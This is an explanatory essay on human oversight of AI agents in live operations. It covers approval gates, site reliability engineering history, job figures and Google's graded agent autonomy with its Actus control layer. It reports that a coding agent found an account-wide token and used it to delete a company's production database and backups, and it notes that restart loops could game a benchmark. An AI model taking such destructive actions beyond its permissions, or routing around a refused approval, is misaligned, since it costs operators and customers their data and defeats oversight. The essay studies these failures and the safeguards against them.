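# Will Human Operators Who Oversee AI Deployments Be Automated Out of the Loop?

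## What do the people who oversee AI deployments do?

People who oversee AI deployments watch AI systems in live use, decide which of the systems' actions may go ahead, and repair the damage when something goes wrong. A deployment is an AI system that an organisation has put to real work, with customers or data depending on it. The people who run or supervise it are its operators, as distinct from its end users, although in a small company the same person is often both. Most of the work resembles what computer operations staff have done for decades. Software has taken over much of that older work, and AI models are now taking over parts of the newer work, so it is an open question how much of it people will still do in a few years, and how well.

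AI agents need the most watching. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, such as running commands or changing files. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes this process as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs something from a person. It divides an agent into four parts: the model, the instructions and limits around it, the tools it can call, and the environment it runs in. Operators usually have little control over the model but a lot over the other three parts, and they can exercise it before the agent starts by deciding what the agent can access.

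The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, draws a related distinction between an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) and its autonomy (how much it decides for itself). An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a model with read-only access to a database can't delete it, even if it has complete freedom in how it investigates.

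### A full disk

Suppose a small company runs an online shop on a rented server. The disk is nearly full, and when it fills the shop will stop taking orders. An engineer asks an agent to free some space. The agent finds a large volume (a section of the disk that the server treats as a separate drive) that appears from its name to be left over from a test that ended last year. It proposes to delete the volume. But the shop moved its database there in the spring, and the volume now holds every customer's orders.

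Operators mostly rely on monitoring to notice problems. Monitoring software tracks the state of a live system and calls a person when one is needed. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's book on running live services, lists three valid outputs for monitoring: an alert when a person must act at once, a ticket when action can wait a few days, and a log that nobody reads unless something else prompts them to. The filling disk would have produced a ticket last week and an alert this morning. The agent's plan to delete a volume goes into the log. Unless someone has written a rule to send an alert about deletions, the software won't call anyone until the shop has broken, and the engineer can notice the problem beforehand only by reading the proposal on her screen.

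An approval gate determines whether an overseer sees a proposed action. The gate is a point at which an action cannot go ahead until a person or a program permits it. Anthropic lets users choose, for each kind of action, whether the agent may always take it, must ask first, or may never take it. IMDA advises organisations to require a person's approval before irreversible actions, and gives deleting a database as an example of a step where even a largely independent agent waits. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking, asks again in each new session before editing them, and can remember a permission to run a command for a whole project. An engineer who allowed a delete command in March to clear out temporary files could find in June that the same permission covers a much more harmful deletion. To guard against this, CodeBuddy can require fresh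 approval for a command that looks suspicious, even if it resembles one the user allowed before.

Access controls can also block an agent's command. If the agent's account doesn't have permission to delete volumes, the server will reject a command to delete one even if an engineer approves it.

Somebody might still interrupt the command once it is running. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes a "Red Button" at Google that lets engineers pause every agent action in progress and block new ones. This is useful when an agent is partway through a long repair, but much less so against a deletion, which is a single step and takes seconds.

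Something close to this happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, the hosting company. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token for the whole account on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion request. Railway's API carried out the request immediately. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had never extended that delay to API requests,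 but has now done so.

Restoring the data is part of incident response, which covers noticing a failure in a live system, finding the cause, limiting the harm and getting the service back. In Google's *Managing Incidents*, one person commands the response, another leads the technical work (and only that person's team may change the system), a third keeps everybody informed, and a planner handles longer-term matters such as handovers between shifts. At the online shop, the engineer would do all four jobs. She would probably take the shop offline first so that no new orders get lost. Engineers call this a mitigation, an action that limits the harm before anyone has fixed the cause. Then she would load last night's backup and accept the loss of today's orders.

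Recovery was harder for PocketOS. The deletion made its backups appear to be gone too, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the company rebuilt what it could by hand. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the database. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. The OECD entry lists significant data loss, but it may describe an earlier stage. The people who recovered the database worked for Railway and had no part in the decision that caused the damage.

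Responsibility for the loss is less clear. According to TechSpot, PocketOS's founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, since one request could wipe a volume and its backups without any confirmation. IMDA holds the organisation deploying an agent accountable, along with the people in it, and divides the duties among them: leaders define the permitted uses, product teams test and monitor, security teams set baseline protections, and users follow the policies. Contracts are supposed to specify the obligations of outside suppliers. At the online shop, responsibility could fall on the engineer who clicked "approve", the manager who let the agent have deletion rights, the host, which may or may not offer an undo, or the developer of the model. The engineer is the easiest to identify, but she may not have been the one who could most easily have prevented the loss.

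### In, on and out of the loop

People who oversee AI deployments are usually described as in, on or out of the loop, terms used earlier in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to sort robotic weapons by whether they fire only on a human command, fire under the supervision of a human who can override them, or fire with no human input. In computer operations, a person is in the loop if she must approve each action, and on the loop if she watches and can interrupt. People are out of the loop when nobody is in a position to do either in time.

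The last two words of that definition matter. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. An engineer who watches the agent's commands scroll past and has a working stop button is on the loop for most of what the agent does, but she is effectively out of it for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

One agent can therefore be overseen in different ways for different actions. It might read files freely but need permission to delete them. Oversight also changes as users gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's study of millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent. Experienced users let more actions through automatically, but also interrupted more often when something looked wrong. This move from in the loop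 to on the loop seems sensible, though the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many bad actions went uninterrupted. Google's engineers use a finer scale, from L0 to L4, for how much of incident response is automated.

### Four things that automation could take away

The claim that automation will push operators out of the loop can mean four different things, so people can easily argue about it while each has a different meaning in mind.

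The claim that operators will be automated out of the loop can be about jobs or tasks. For a shoe shop, the claim about jobs is that it will stop employing anyone to look after its servers. The claim about tasks is that a program, rather than a person, will inspect the disk, read the proposal and restore the backup. Either the job or the human tasks can disappear without the other. An engineer might keep her job but spend her time writing rules for agents and never look at a disk again. Or the shop might employ no engineer, and its owner might approve server commands.

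The claim can also be about the right to decide, meaning whether a person may still refuse the deletion and so prevent it. Or it can be about what that person could do with the right, which depends on their oversight capacity, the attention, understanding, skill and authority that people need to notice a problem and change the outcome.

An operator can keep the right to decide but lose the ability to use it. Suppose the engineer's approval gate works perfectly, and this is her fortieth request of the day. The first thirty-nine were harmless, and people are known to pay less attention after many such requests (approval fatigue). The request reads "remove unused volume, frees 200 GB". An agent set up the storage, so she has never learned how it is laid out, and she has not restored a database by hand in two years. The disk will fill in ten minutes, and she clicks "approve". She still had the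 right to refuse, and an auditor would find a human decision on record, but it is hard to say what she contributed to it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more exact account of what she lacks in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They say the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would avert the harm. She needs self-control, the ability to choose that action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep her attention on the work. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk.

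The engineer has causal power if her refusal actually stops the deletion. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. Her refusal would be close to a pseudo-option if the agent could then find a token on the machine and delete the volume another way. She lacks epistemic access, because nothing in front of her connects the volume with the customers' orders. Her self-control is doubtful after thirty-nine requests. Her intentions are good, but she also wants the shop to stay open, and her manager may well judge her on that. The design of her job matters here as well as her character. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same four conditions to the overseer's work environment and suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

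Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are jointly enough for moral responsibility. If that is right, an organisation that requires a person's approval without giving them the means to judge has someone to blame but not someone who is fully responsible. There is some evidence that people in this position feel less connected to the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and perceived a weaker causal link to a crash than those who had one. These are self-reports, so they don't show how much worse such people perform.

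If a program catches bad deletions more reliably than a tired engineer does, her limited capacity to catch them doesn't seem to matter for that task. It becomes a problem when the company still requires her to click "approve" but no person or program actually checks the deletion. An overseer's capacity depends on the tools and the schedule at least as much as on the person, and small changes to the example would restore much of the engineer's. The request could include the facts that the volume received new data two minutes ago and that the deletion is permanent, or a 48-hour undo could give her time to find out.

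### The closest precedent, and where it fails

Computer operations has already been through a version of this. Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice of having software engineers, also called SREs, run live services and automate the operational work. It began at Google in 2003, when the company asked Ben Treynor Sloss, a software engineer, to run a production team of seven. Before that, companies usually hired systems administrators to do much of the work by hand, and hired more of them as the service grew. SREs are supposed to write programs to do the repetitive part, which they call toil, meaning manual operational work that grows with the size of the service and that a machine could do. Google caps operational work at half of an SRE's time so that they can spend the rest removing the need for it.

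DevOps is a looser and wider movement that grew out of several companies around the same time. Its core practice is that the same teams build and run software, releasing it in small, frequent, automated steps. Google's *How SRE Relates to DevOps* contrasts this with committees that met monthly to review documented plans for each change. Those committees put experienced people in the loop for every change. DevOps practitioners came to think this was close to the opposite of good practice, and that automated tests and a quick way to undo bad changes would work better.

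Site reliability engineers (SREs) are the closest precedent for AI oversight because their tasks are nearly the same. They watch live systems, control risky changes and respond to incidents, and their profession has spent two decades deciding which of those tasks a person should do. Google describes its automated handling of changes as removing humans from the loop, and gives fatigue and inattention as reasons. Many of the safeguards SREs use also apply directly to AI agents. For example, an undo window works the same way whether a person or an agent asked for the deletion. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a control program at Google that checks whether there is enough spare capacity before it takes part of a service out of use, and applies the same check to requests from people and agents.

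The comparison's main weakness is that an AI agent, unlike a server, chooses its actions. An engineer can read an ordinary clean-up script, such as one that deletes files older than thirty days from one folder, and see beforehand what it will delete. The agent in the example decides what to delete as it goes, and may choose a volume that nobody thought to protect. Conventional monitoring would also miss the error at first, because it measures free disk space and the deletion leaves plenty. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the action with what the engineer wanted, which is harder to measure than the state of a disk.

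Abdelwahab adds that a person who realises he has made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make matters worse. This is too strong as a general rule, and it comes from a hosting company explaining how a customer's database was deleted through the company's own interface. Anthropic trains its models to pause when a task is ambiguous, and the study that Digital Watch summarises found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. But an agent can only ask about what it recognises as uncertain, and the agent in the example did not treat the name on the volume as uncertain. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's mistakes in a live system can spread further and faster than a human operator's.

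## Did automating computer infrastructure remove the people who ran it?

Automation took over many of system administrators' tasks but removed few of their jobs. In the early 2000s, administrators often created user accounts, checked that backups had run and moved work from broken servers to spare ones by hand. Programs can now do all of this. Yet the United States had only about 5% fewer administrators in 2024 than in 2010, and some people who would once have been administrators probably now work as developers or site reliability engineers.

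### Toil and the 50% rule

Google first had to decide which manual work to eliminate. *Eliminating Toil*, a chapter of Google's book on SRE, lists three signs of toil besides those already mentioned (manual, automatable and growing with the service): the work is repetitive, it is done in reaction to an interruption, and it leaves the service no better than before. A task can be toil without having all six.

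Google generally doesn't count work that needs human judgment as toil, but it makes an exception when a simpler design would remove the need for that judgment. For example, a badly designed service might call its engineers several times a day with problems that each take a lot of thought, and Google counts that work as toil until somebody redesigns the service. By this standard, the engineer at the online shop who answers forty approval requests a day is doing toil. She may think about each one, but a 48-hour undo would make much of that thinking unnecessary. The work is also repetitive and reactive, leaves the system no better, and grows with the number of agents.

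Google caps toil at 50% because it tends to expand until it fills the week. To enforce the cap, Google measures how its SREs spend their time. When a team goes over the limit, managers send the extra tickets back to the developers who built the service, or put those developers on call for it, until the load drops to 50%. This gives developers a good reason to build services that need little attention.

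In Google's own surveys, site reliability engineers (SREs) spent about 33% of their time on toil on average, although some reported none and others 80%. On-call work makes it hard to go much lower. In each cycle, a typical SRE spends one week as the first person to call and another as the backup. That is 33% of each person's time in a team of six, and 25% in a team of eight. Automation can make those weeks quieter, but somebody still has to be available.

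### A database that repairs itself

In a chapter called "The Evolution of Automation at Google", Google describes five stages that a task goes through, using database failover as the example. Large databases usually run as several copies, and one of them, the master, accepts all changes. If the master's machine breaks, another copy has to take over, and engineers call this switch a failover. The stages are:

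1. A person carries out the failover by hand.
2. An engineer writes a script for it and keeps it in her own directory.
3. She adds the database to a general failover script that everyone uses.
4. The database comes with its own failover script.
5. The database notices the problem and fails over without anyone's help.

In the first four stages the work gets faster, but a person apparently still decides when to start it and leaves the loop only in the fifth. Google prefers the fifth stage partly because separate scripts go out of date when the system around them changes. Scripts for rare events are especially fragile because months can pass before anyone finds out that one no longer works.

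Google's advertising database went through most of this. By 2008 its site reliability engineers had already automated the worst of the routine work, and they wanted to move the database onto Borg, the system that assigns Google's programs to machines. But Borg automatically moves programs between machines, sometimes once or twice a week. Each time it moved a master database, people would have to carry out a failover, which took them 30 to 90 minutes. Two failovers a week would mean one to three hours of downtime, and Google put the best possible availability at 99%, which was too low for the business. The team worked out that each failover had to take less than 30 seconds, and no procedure that waits for a person could be that fast.

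In 2009 the team finished a program called Decider, which completed 95% of failovers in under 30 seconds. Time spent on routine operations fell by 95%, and the failure of a single database task no longer paged anybody. The team later automated changes to the database's structure. The automation required developers to rewrite every application that used the database so that it could handle short interruptions. The SREs said they had automated themselves out of that job, but they used the free time to improve other parts of the infrastructure.

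Speed mattered more than wages in this case. Borg, itself a form of automation, had caused the frequent failovers that further automation then handled. Google could have kept people in the loop only by giving up Borg. A company using AI agents could end up in a similar position if the agents act too often for anyone to approve each step. It would then have to remove the approvals or use fewer agents.

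The same chapter also describes some failures. In one, engineers had deliberately left the first disk unused on the machines of a large storage cluster to make it respond faster. A year later, a program for setting up machines treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data and was safe to wipe. It instantly erased everything in the cluster, and Google avoided losing the data only because it had other live copies. The agent at the online shop made a very similar mistake, so the difference between scripts and agents is probably one of degree.

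Another failure shows why automation still needs people who understand the system. Google had a dedicated team run other teams' scripts for starting services in new clusters. This worked well at first, but engineers were making over a thousand changes a day to the affected systems, and the team running the scripts no longer knew the services well enough to keep up. The scripts began to miss steps, and Google eventually made each service's own team responsible for its automation again.

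### NoOps

In *I Don’t Want DevOps. I Want NoOps* (2011), Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, suggested the name "NoOps" for where this automation was heading. He argued that developers should be able to rent computing power from a cloud, release software through automated tools, and never speak to an operations professional again. He still expected operations staff to run the infrastructure and supply the tools, although people often remember his argument as a forecast that they would disappear. According to TechTarget, Glenn O'Donnell, who co-wrote Forrester's longer report on the idea, expected some operations jobs to become unnecessary and others to become more business-oriented.

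Some cloud companies made bolder predictions. InfoQ's *NoOps* (2012) reports that Lucas Carlson, the founder of AppFog, predicted that 2013 would be the year of NoOps for start-ups. He expected their developers to spend 5% of their time on operations, down from 40%. AppFog sold a service that would handle the rest, so he had a commercial interest in the prediction.

Netflix's cloud architect, Adrian Cockcroft, said that his company had already reached NoOps because its streaming product had no operations team. By his description, developers released their own code, received the alerts when it broke, and took turns on call, while a program decided how many servers to run. John Allspaw, who ran operations at Etsy, objected that what was being called NoOps still included operations. He seems to have been right, at least about Netflix, where developers took the calls that would have gone to an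 operations team. The cloud companies also employed many operations specialists.

By 2017 another Forrester analyst was calling NoOps "ultimately unlikely", arguing that companies can automate repetitive work but that the interesting part of operations is at the limit of what people can predict. Data Center Knowledge's *NoOps* later described it as a pipe dream that was slowly getting closer. The narrower prediction has proved more accurate. A small start-up can now often release software without employing an operations specialist, because its developers and cloud provider share the work.

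### What happened to the jobs

Official forecasters made the opposite mistake. In March 2012 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Network and Computer Systems Administrators*, an entry in its handbook of occupations, listed 347,200 administrators in 2010 and projected 28% growth by 2020. The Bureau expected firms to invest in faster technology and mobile networks and to need people to run them. The 2025 edition of the entry listed 331,500 administrators in 2024, a quarter below the Bureau's projection for 2020.

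The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives the equivalent figures for developers, who now outnumber administrators by about five to one.

| Occupation | Edition | Jobs at the start | Projected jobs | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System administrators | 2012 | 347,200 (2010) | 443,800 (2020) | +28% |
| System administrators | 2025 | 331,500 (2024) | 317,700 (2034) | −4% |
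| Software developers | 2026 | 1,717,800 (2025) | 1,892,600 (2035) | +10% |

A 4% decline is mild enough that it could happen without layoffs. It amounts to 13,800 jobs over a decade, while the bureau expects about 14,300 openings for administrators every year as people retire or change occupation.

Automation's share of the decline is harder to determine. The bureau gives three reasons for the decline: developers who practise DevOps are doing some of the administrators' tasks, outside companies are providing networks as a service, and administrators are automating their own routine work. Only the third removes work from people altogether. The bureau also changed its occupation codes between the two editions, and it has no separate category for SREs. Someone who answered alerts as an administrator in 2010 and answers them as an SRE today may have changed rows in the table while doing much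 the same work. So the number of people doing operations has probably held up better than the number of administrators.

The projections deserve less weight than the counts. A month before the new figures came out, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) was still publishing projected growth of 15.8% for developers over the decade to 2034. The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes rather than exact values. It also says that the Bureau's adjustments for emerging technologies are generally conservative. The projections would therefore be slow to show a large effect from AI agents even if one were coming.

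### How much manual work remains

Surveys of the people who still do the work suggest plenty of toil is left. Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) draws on 418 responses from July and August 2025. The median respondent said roughly 34% of their work was toil. A quarter said 20% or less, and a quarter said 50% or more. Catchpoint sells monitoring software, so it benefits if readers think operations take too much effort. The answers are also personal estimates, and more than half the respondents managed other people.

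Catchpoint reports that toil rose from the year before, but its figures for earlier years are confusing. Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026), a blog post about the survey, describes a gradual decline from 2020 to 2024, a rise in 2025, and then a jump from 20% to 34%. Other pages from the company give 25% or 30% for earlier years. I would be surprised if SREs' manual work grew by more than half in twelve months, and 20% is also the lower quartile in the 2026 results, so somebody may have mixed up two numbers. I wouldn't infer a trend from these figures.

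The survey does suggest that automation has not brought toil close to zero. Google's average of 33% dates from about a decade earlier and covers a single company, so its closeness to 34% may be a coincidence. But we would expect a steady share if teams use the time they save to run more services. Google expected something like this, because although its SREs should in theory end up with almost no operational work, growth and new features keep producing more.

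Among respondents to Catchpoint's survey whose organisations had adopted AI, 49% said it had reduced toil, 35% saw no change and 16% reported an increase. Directors were more likely to see a reduction than engineers who don't manage staff (60% against 38%). The engineers are closer to the work, so their answers are probably more reliable. Catchpoint suggests that they have taken on new chores, such as checking the AI's suggestions and explaining its actions to others.

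### Ten times the services, the same number of people

A simple formula explains how automation can succeed without removing anyone:

human load = number of services × incidents per service × share not automated × time per incident

Suppose a company runs 60 services, each with two incidents a month, and people spend four hours on every incident, including the write-up. That takes 60 × 2 × 4 = 480 hours a month. The company then grows to 600 services and automates the response to 90% of incidents. Automation now handles 1,080 incidents a month, but the remaining 120 still take people 480 hours, so the company needs as many people as before.

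More generally, if the number of services grows by a factor of g and nothing else changes, the automated share has to reach 1 − 1/g to keep the human workload constant. Tenfold growth requires 90%, and thousandfold growth requires 99.9%. Google's *Lessons learned from two decades of Site Reliability Engineering* puts the company's computing power at over 1,000 times what it was 20 years earlier, with far less effort per server, though computing power is only a rough guide to the number of services. At such high levels of automation, a small drop in the automated share can greatly increase the human workload. A drop from 99% to 98% doubles it.

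Growth protects jobs only while it keeps up with automation. If the company stays at 60 services and automates 90% of incidents, the load falls to 48 hours a month. Growth also does little for local staff if it happens elsewhere. When a thousand small shops move to the same cloud provider, one team there can replace the work of a thousand separate administrators, and the provider may create far fewer jobs than the shops lose. Better design can also reduce the number of incidents per service, which leaves less work for both people and programs.

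Even so, the number of jobs doesn't fall steadily with the hours of work, because somebody has to be on call. Google aims for at most two events per shift of 8 to 12 hours, so that the engineer has time to fix each problem and investigate it properly. With 12-hour shifts, one on-call position can therefore handle about 120 events a month, which is the number the 60 services produce. Automating the response to 90% of these events leaves 12 a month, or one every five shifts, but the company still needs a team large enough to cover every shift, day and night. Google considers fewer than one event per shift a waste of the engineer's time, so one team would probably take over another's services, and several jobs could then go at once.

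AI agents could change every term in the formula. A company can start a hundred agents far faster than it can hire one engineer. Google attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in live systems, so agents that make more changes may cause more incidents. Agents may also resolve incidents that older scripts couldn't, and Google is now trying to use them this way. Whether people have more or less work will depend on which effect is larger, not just on the number of agents.

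The average incident will probably take longer than four hours, though. Engineers automate the familiar, well-defined failures first, so people are left with failures that nobody anticipated and failures of the automation itself. If the remaining incidents take three times as long, the company with 600 services needs 1,440 hours a month instead of 480. To get back to 480, it would have to automate about 97% of incidents, and the last few percent are probably the hardest to automate. The people on call would also have less routine work to learn from. At Google, new hires used to learn how a service worked inside by starting it in a new cluster.

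## How much incident response do AI agents now handle?

AI agents at Google and Anthropic now do much of the early investigation when a live system fails, and Google's agents also repair some minor incidents without human approval. Neither company has published the share of incidents that agents resolve alone. The fullest description is Google's white paper on AI in site reliability engineering (SRE), which Devineni, in *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint*, dates to 28 May 2026. In the white paper, Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain in detail how Google's system should work but give much less information about how well it performs.

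### Five levels of autonomy

Google grades its automation by who performs each of five functions in an incident.

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve a repair | Carry it out | Resolve in several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
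| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

Papapanagiotou and colleagues use slightly different names in their table and their text. The table's "Mitigate" column is what they call approval in the text, the decision that a repair may go ahead. "Actuate" means carrying out the repair. "Self Direct", the last column, corresponds to what they elsewhere call multi-step resolution, which means trying a repair, watching what happens, and then undoing it or trying another until the service is stable. At L0, people do everything according to the text, but software already does the monitoring according to the table. The table is probably closer to practice, since software was alerting Google's engineers long before the company had AI agents.

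Up to L2, people are in the loop because they must approve every change. At L3, an agent acts by itself on specific, well-understood kinds of incident, and Google often notifies an engineer. The engineer is then either on the loop or out of it, depending on when the notice arrives and how quickly the repair takes effect. Google doesn't seem to consider L2 permanent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give two reasons for an agent to be at L2: a safety check has failed, or engineers need a short period to learn to trust it.

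Google requires more evidence at each level. An agent reaches L1 more or less as soon as the tools exist and engineers use them. For L2, Google wants more confidence that the agent proposes the right repairs, and a safe way for it to carry them out. For L3, the critical step, the agent must show high precision (most of the repairs it proposes must be correct) on a particular kind of incident for long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. For L4, it must manage complicated and unfamiliar incidents from start to finish. Google hasn't published the success rate it requires for any level, so outsiders can't tell how strict the requirements are.

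### Where the test answers come from

Google tests its agents against decisions that its engineers made in past incidents. A program called IRM Analyzer assembles the engineers' chat messages, notes and command histories into a timeline of what they suspected, tried and finally did. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the software also suggests a precise description of the repair, which she can accept, correct or reject. Google calls an answer "gold" if a human expert has verified it. A program generates "silver" answers, which Google calibrates against the gold ones, and simple rules generate far cruder "bronze" answers.

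Every night, Google runs the agents on a changing set of recent incidents. An AI model grades their reasoning, and an ordinary program checks that the final repair exactly matches the reference answer. An agent that recommends "roll back" gets no credit unless it also names the right program and version.

Errors in the gold answers matter a lot when the required precision is high. If 5% of the answers are wrong, an agent that always chose the right repair would score 95%, and one that reproduced the labellers' mistakes could score higher. An engineer who is tired after fixing an incident at night might accept the suggested description without reading it closely. Google checks a varied sample of incidents by hand to limit such errors. But even a correct gold answer only records the repair an engineer chose under pressure, and there may have been a better one.

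Google could have fewer of these answers to use as agents improve. Once an agent handles a kind of incident at L3, engineers no longer make decisions about it, and the old decisions go out of date as the systems change. Google would then have to ask experts to judge incidents they hadn't worked on, which is probably slower and less reliable than recording what engineers did in incidents they handled.

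### One alert, step by step

Suppose a new release makes a Google service return errors in one cluster of machines. A system called AI Alert intercepts the resulting alert before it reaches an engineer and spends about two minutes gathering context. Google keeps this step short because the problem affects users in the meantime. AI Alert searches logs, recent changes and similar past incidents in parallel, then attaches its findings to the alert with links to the evidence. It can read data but can't change anything. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) says that engineers typically have five minutes to acknowledge a page, so the evidence can be ready by the time they respond.

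A second tool, Incident Hypothesis, gives the engineer one likely cause, in this case the new release, and suggests how to check it. At L1 the automation ends there, and she chooses and carries out the repair herself.

AI Operator, an agent that Google designed to respond first to alerts, goes further. It runs several investigations at once, following examples of how experts investigated similar incidents. Here it proposes to drain the cluster, which means sending its traffic to other clusters. It has to submit the request to Actus, a separate control program between Google's agents and its live systems, because it can't drain the cluster directly.

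Actus turns the request into a concrete plan and does a dry run to predict its effects without changing anything. It also checks that the action relates to an open incident and doesn't conflict with another action in progress. If the checks pass and AI Operator has L3 permission for this kind of incident, Actus drains the cluster. If the risk is too high, perhaps because the region is at its busiest hour, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.

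This separates an AI model, which may answer differently each time, from a program that applies fixed rules. A convincing but mistaken diagnosis therefore can't do more damage than the rules allow. But the rules can establish only that draining the cluster is fairly safe, not that it will help. If the faulty release is already running in every cluster, the drain might pass every check and still leave users with the same errors.

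After the repair, AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. If it can't find the cause, or the situation is outside its limits, it hands the incident to an engineer with a record of everything it has tried. Engineers can also comment on its steps and redirect it while it works. In a very large outage, they can use the Red Button to pause every agent at once or withdraw L3 permission from all of them.

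Both the downgrade and the Red Button return work to people when it is hardest. Once an engineer no longer approves routine repairs, Actus will alert her mainly when something is unusual, and she may have only a few minutes to understand it. Withdrawing L3 everywhere during a major outage would give her the routine repairs as well.

### Which repairs need a person

AI Operator needs an engineer's approval for what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call critical operations (L2) and acts alone on minor incidents (L3). They don't define either term, and it isn't clear which level applies when a minor incident calls for a critical operation. The cautious reading is that an engineer has to approve the operation.

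Google's other accounts from 2026 put more emphasis on human approval. In January, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas described a simulated outage in which Gemini, Google's AI model, proposed restarting a failing program. The engineer found the plan convincing and approved it, but the restart failed. Gemini then found that other programs in the same cluster were healthy, and took under two minutes to trace the fault to a recent configuration change. The engineer's approval had confirmed only that the restart was safe to try, not that it would fix the fault. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas expect the human check to change as Google gains confidence in its agents.

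Matt Zelesko, the head of Google's SRE teams, said in a Google podcast interview, *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, that he wanted engineers to experiment widely with agents for investigation because it changes nothing in the live system. For mitigation, he said "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point", and added that Google allows agents to make only a few types of change. This is hard to reconcile with L3 unless he was describing the general rule and the white paper describes the exceptions, or Google's practice changed between the interview and the white paper. Malesevic and Heiser, who co-wrote the white paper, say in a companion post that agents mitigate incidents on their own "in some cases". Google's agents therefore seem to make some repairs unsupervised, but only in a narrow range of cases.

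The companion post also says that Google doesn't plan to replace older automation that already works. The database that recovers by itself in under 30 seconds doesn't need an AI agent. Agents therefore mostly get the incidents that ordinary programs couldn't handle, so a low success rate for agents wouldn't show that people handle most failures.

Zelesko expects the current caution to be temporary, and thinks SREs will be on call "a lot less" in future. That could affect jobs, because Google often gives a service two SRE teams in distant places so that somebody is always awake to take alerts. He pointed out that much of the organisation's structure follows from this. If on-call work shrinks enough, Google will lose one of its main reasons for keeping so many engineers on each service. He expects the engineers to become generalists who look after a wider range of systems, and the white paper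 says there is little point in preserving manual skills that don't scale.

### The 10% and 44% results

Google has published two figures for how much AI reduces mean time to mitigation, the average time it takes to stop the harm to users.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Incident Hypothesis cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. They say Google is large enough to run A/B tests on such tools, comparing incidents with and without them, so this is the more trustworthy of the two results.

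The larger figure, about 44%, is for Investigation Dashboards. These gather the relevant graphs for an incident on one screen and run checks from a library of more than a hundred written by Google's product teams. The reduction applies only to "supported incidents", and Google doesn't say what it compared these incidents with. Teams probably wrote checks for the failures they knew best, which may have been quicker to fix anyway. Google also says that its anomaly detection increased the number of findings by 195%, but the extra findings help engineers only if they are relevant.

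Both figures come from tools other than AI Operator. Those tools help a person who is still responding to the incident, so the figures show the value of L1 assistance rather than of L2 or L3. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Google hasn't published how many it resolved, how many of its diagnoses were wrong, how often engineers rejected its proposals, or whether it ever made an outage worse. The white paper contains one example of a correct response and one of a failure. After the failure, an AI model critiqued the agent's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan to improve it.

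These savings are small next to the growth Google expects. Its developers are aiming for up to four times as many code changes with AI. If incidents rose in proportion, automation would have to take over 75% of them to keep the human workload from growing. A 44% cut in the time people spend on each incident would still leave them with more than twice as much work as now.

More frequent changes also make it riskier to return to the last version that worked, which is one of the simplest repairs and one engineers often use when a release goes wrong. If agents have submitted dozens of other changes since that version, going back may also remove security fixes that users need. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to rely more on switches that disable a single feature, and on AI that quickly writes a fix for the new version, although such a fix would add a newly written change to a system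 that is already failing.

### Independent tests

Researchers outside Google have published success rates for staged rather than real failures, and these rates have risen quickly. *ITBench* (Jha, 2025) reported that agents resolved only 11.4% of the SRE scenarios in IBM's test. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reused problems from ITBench and a similar test, and the best agent repaired 83.3% of them.

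Those two numbers aren't directly comparable, because Clark and colleagues used only some of the problems and checked the repairs differently. Their checking was an improvement, because ITBench counted an incident as repaired when its alert cleared. A program that kept restarting parts of the system could therefore "solve" 8 of its 18 repair problems without fixing the defect.

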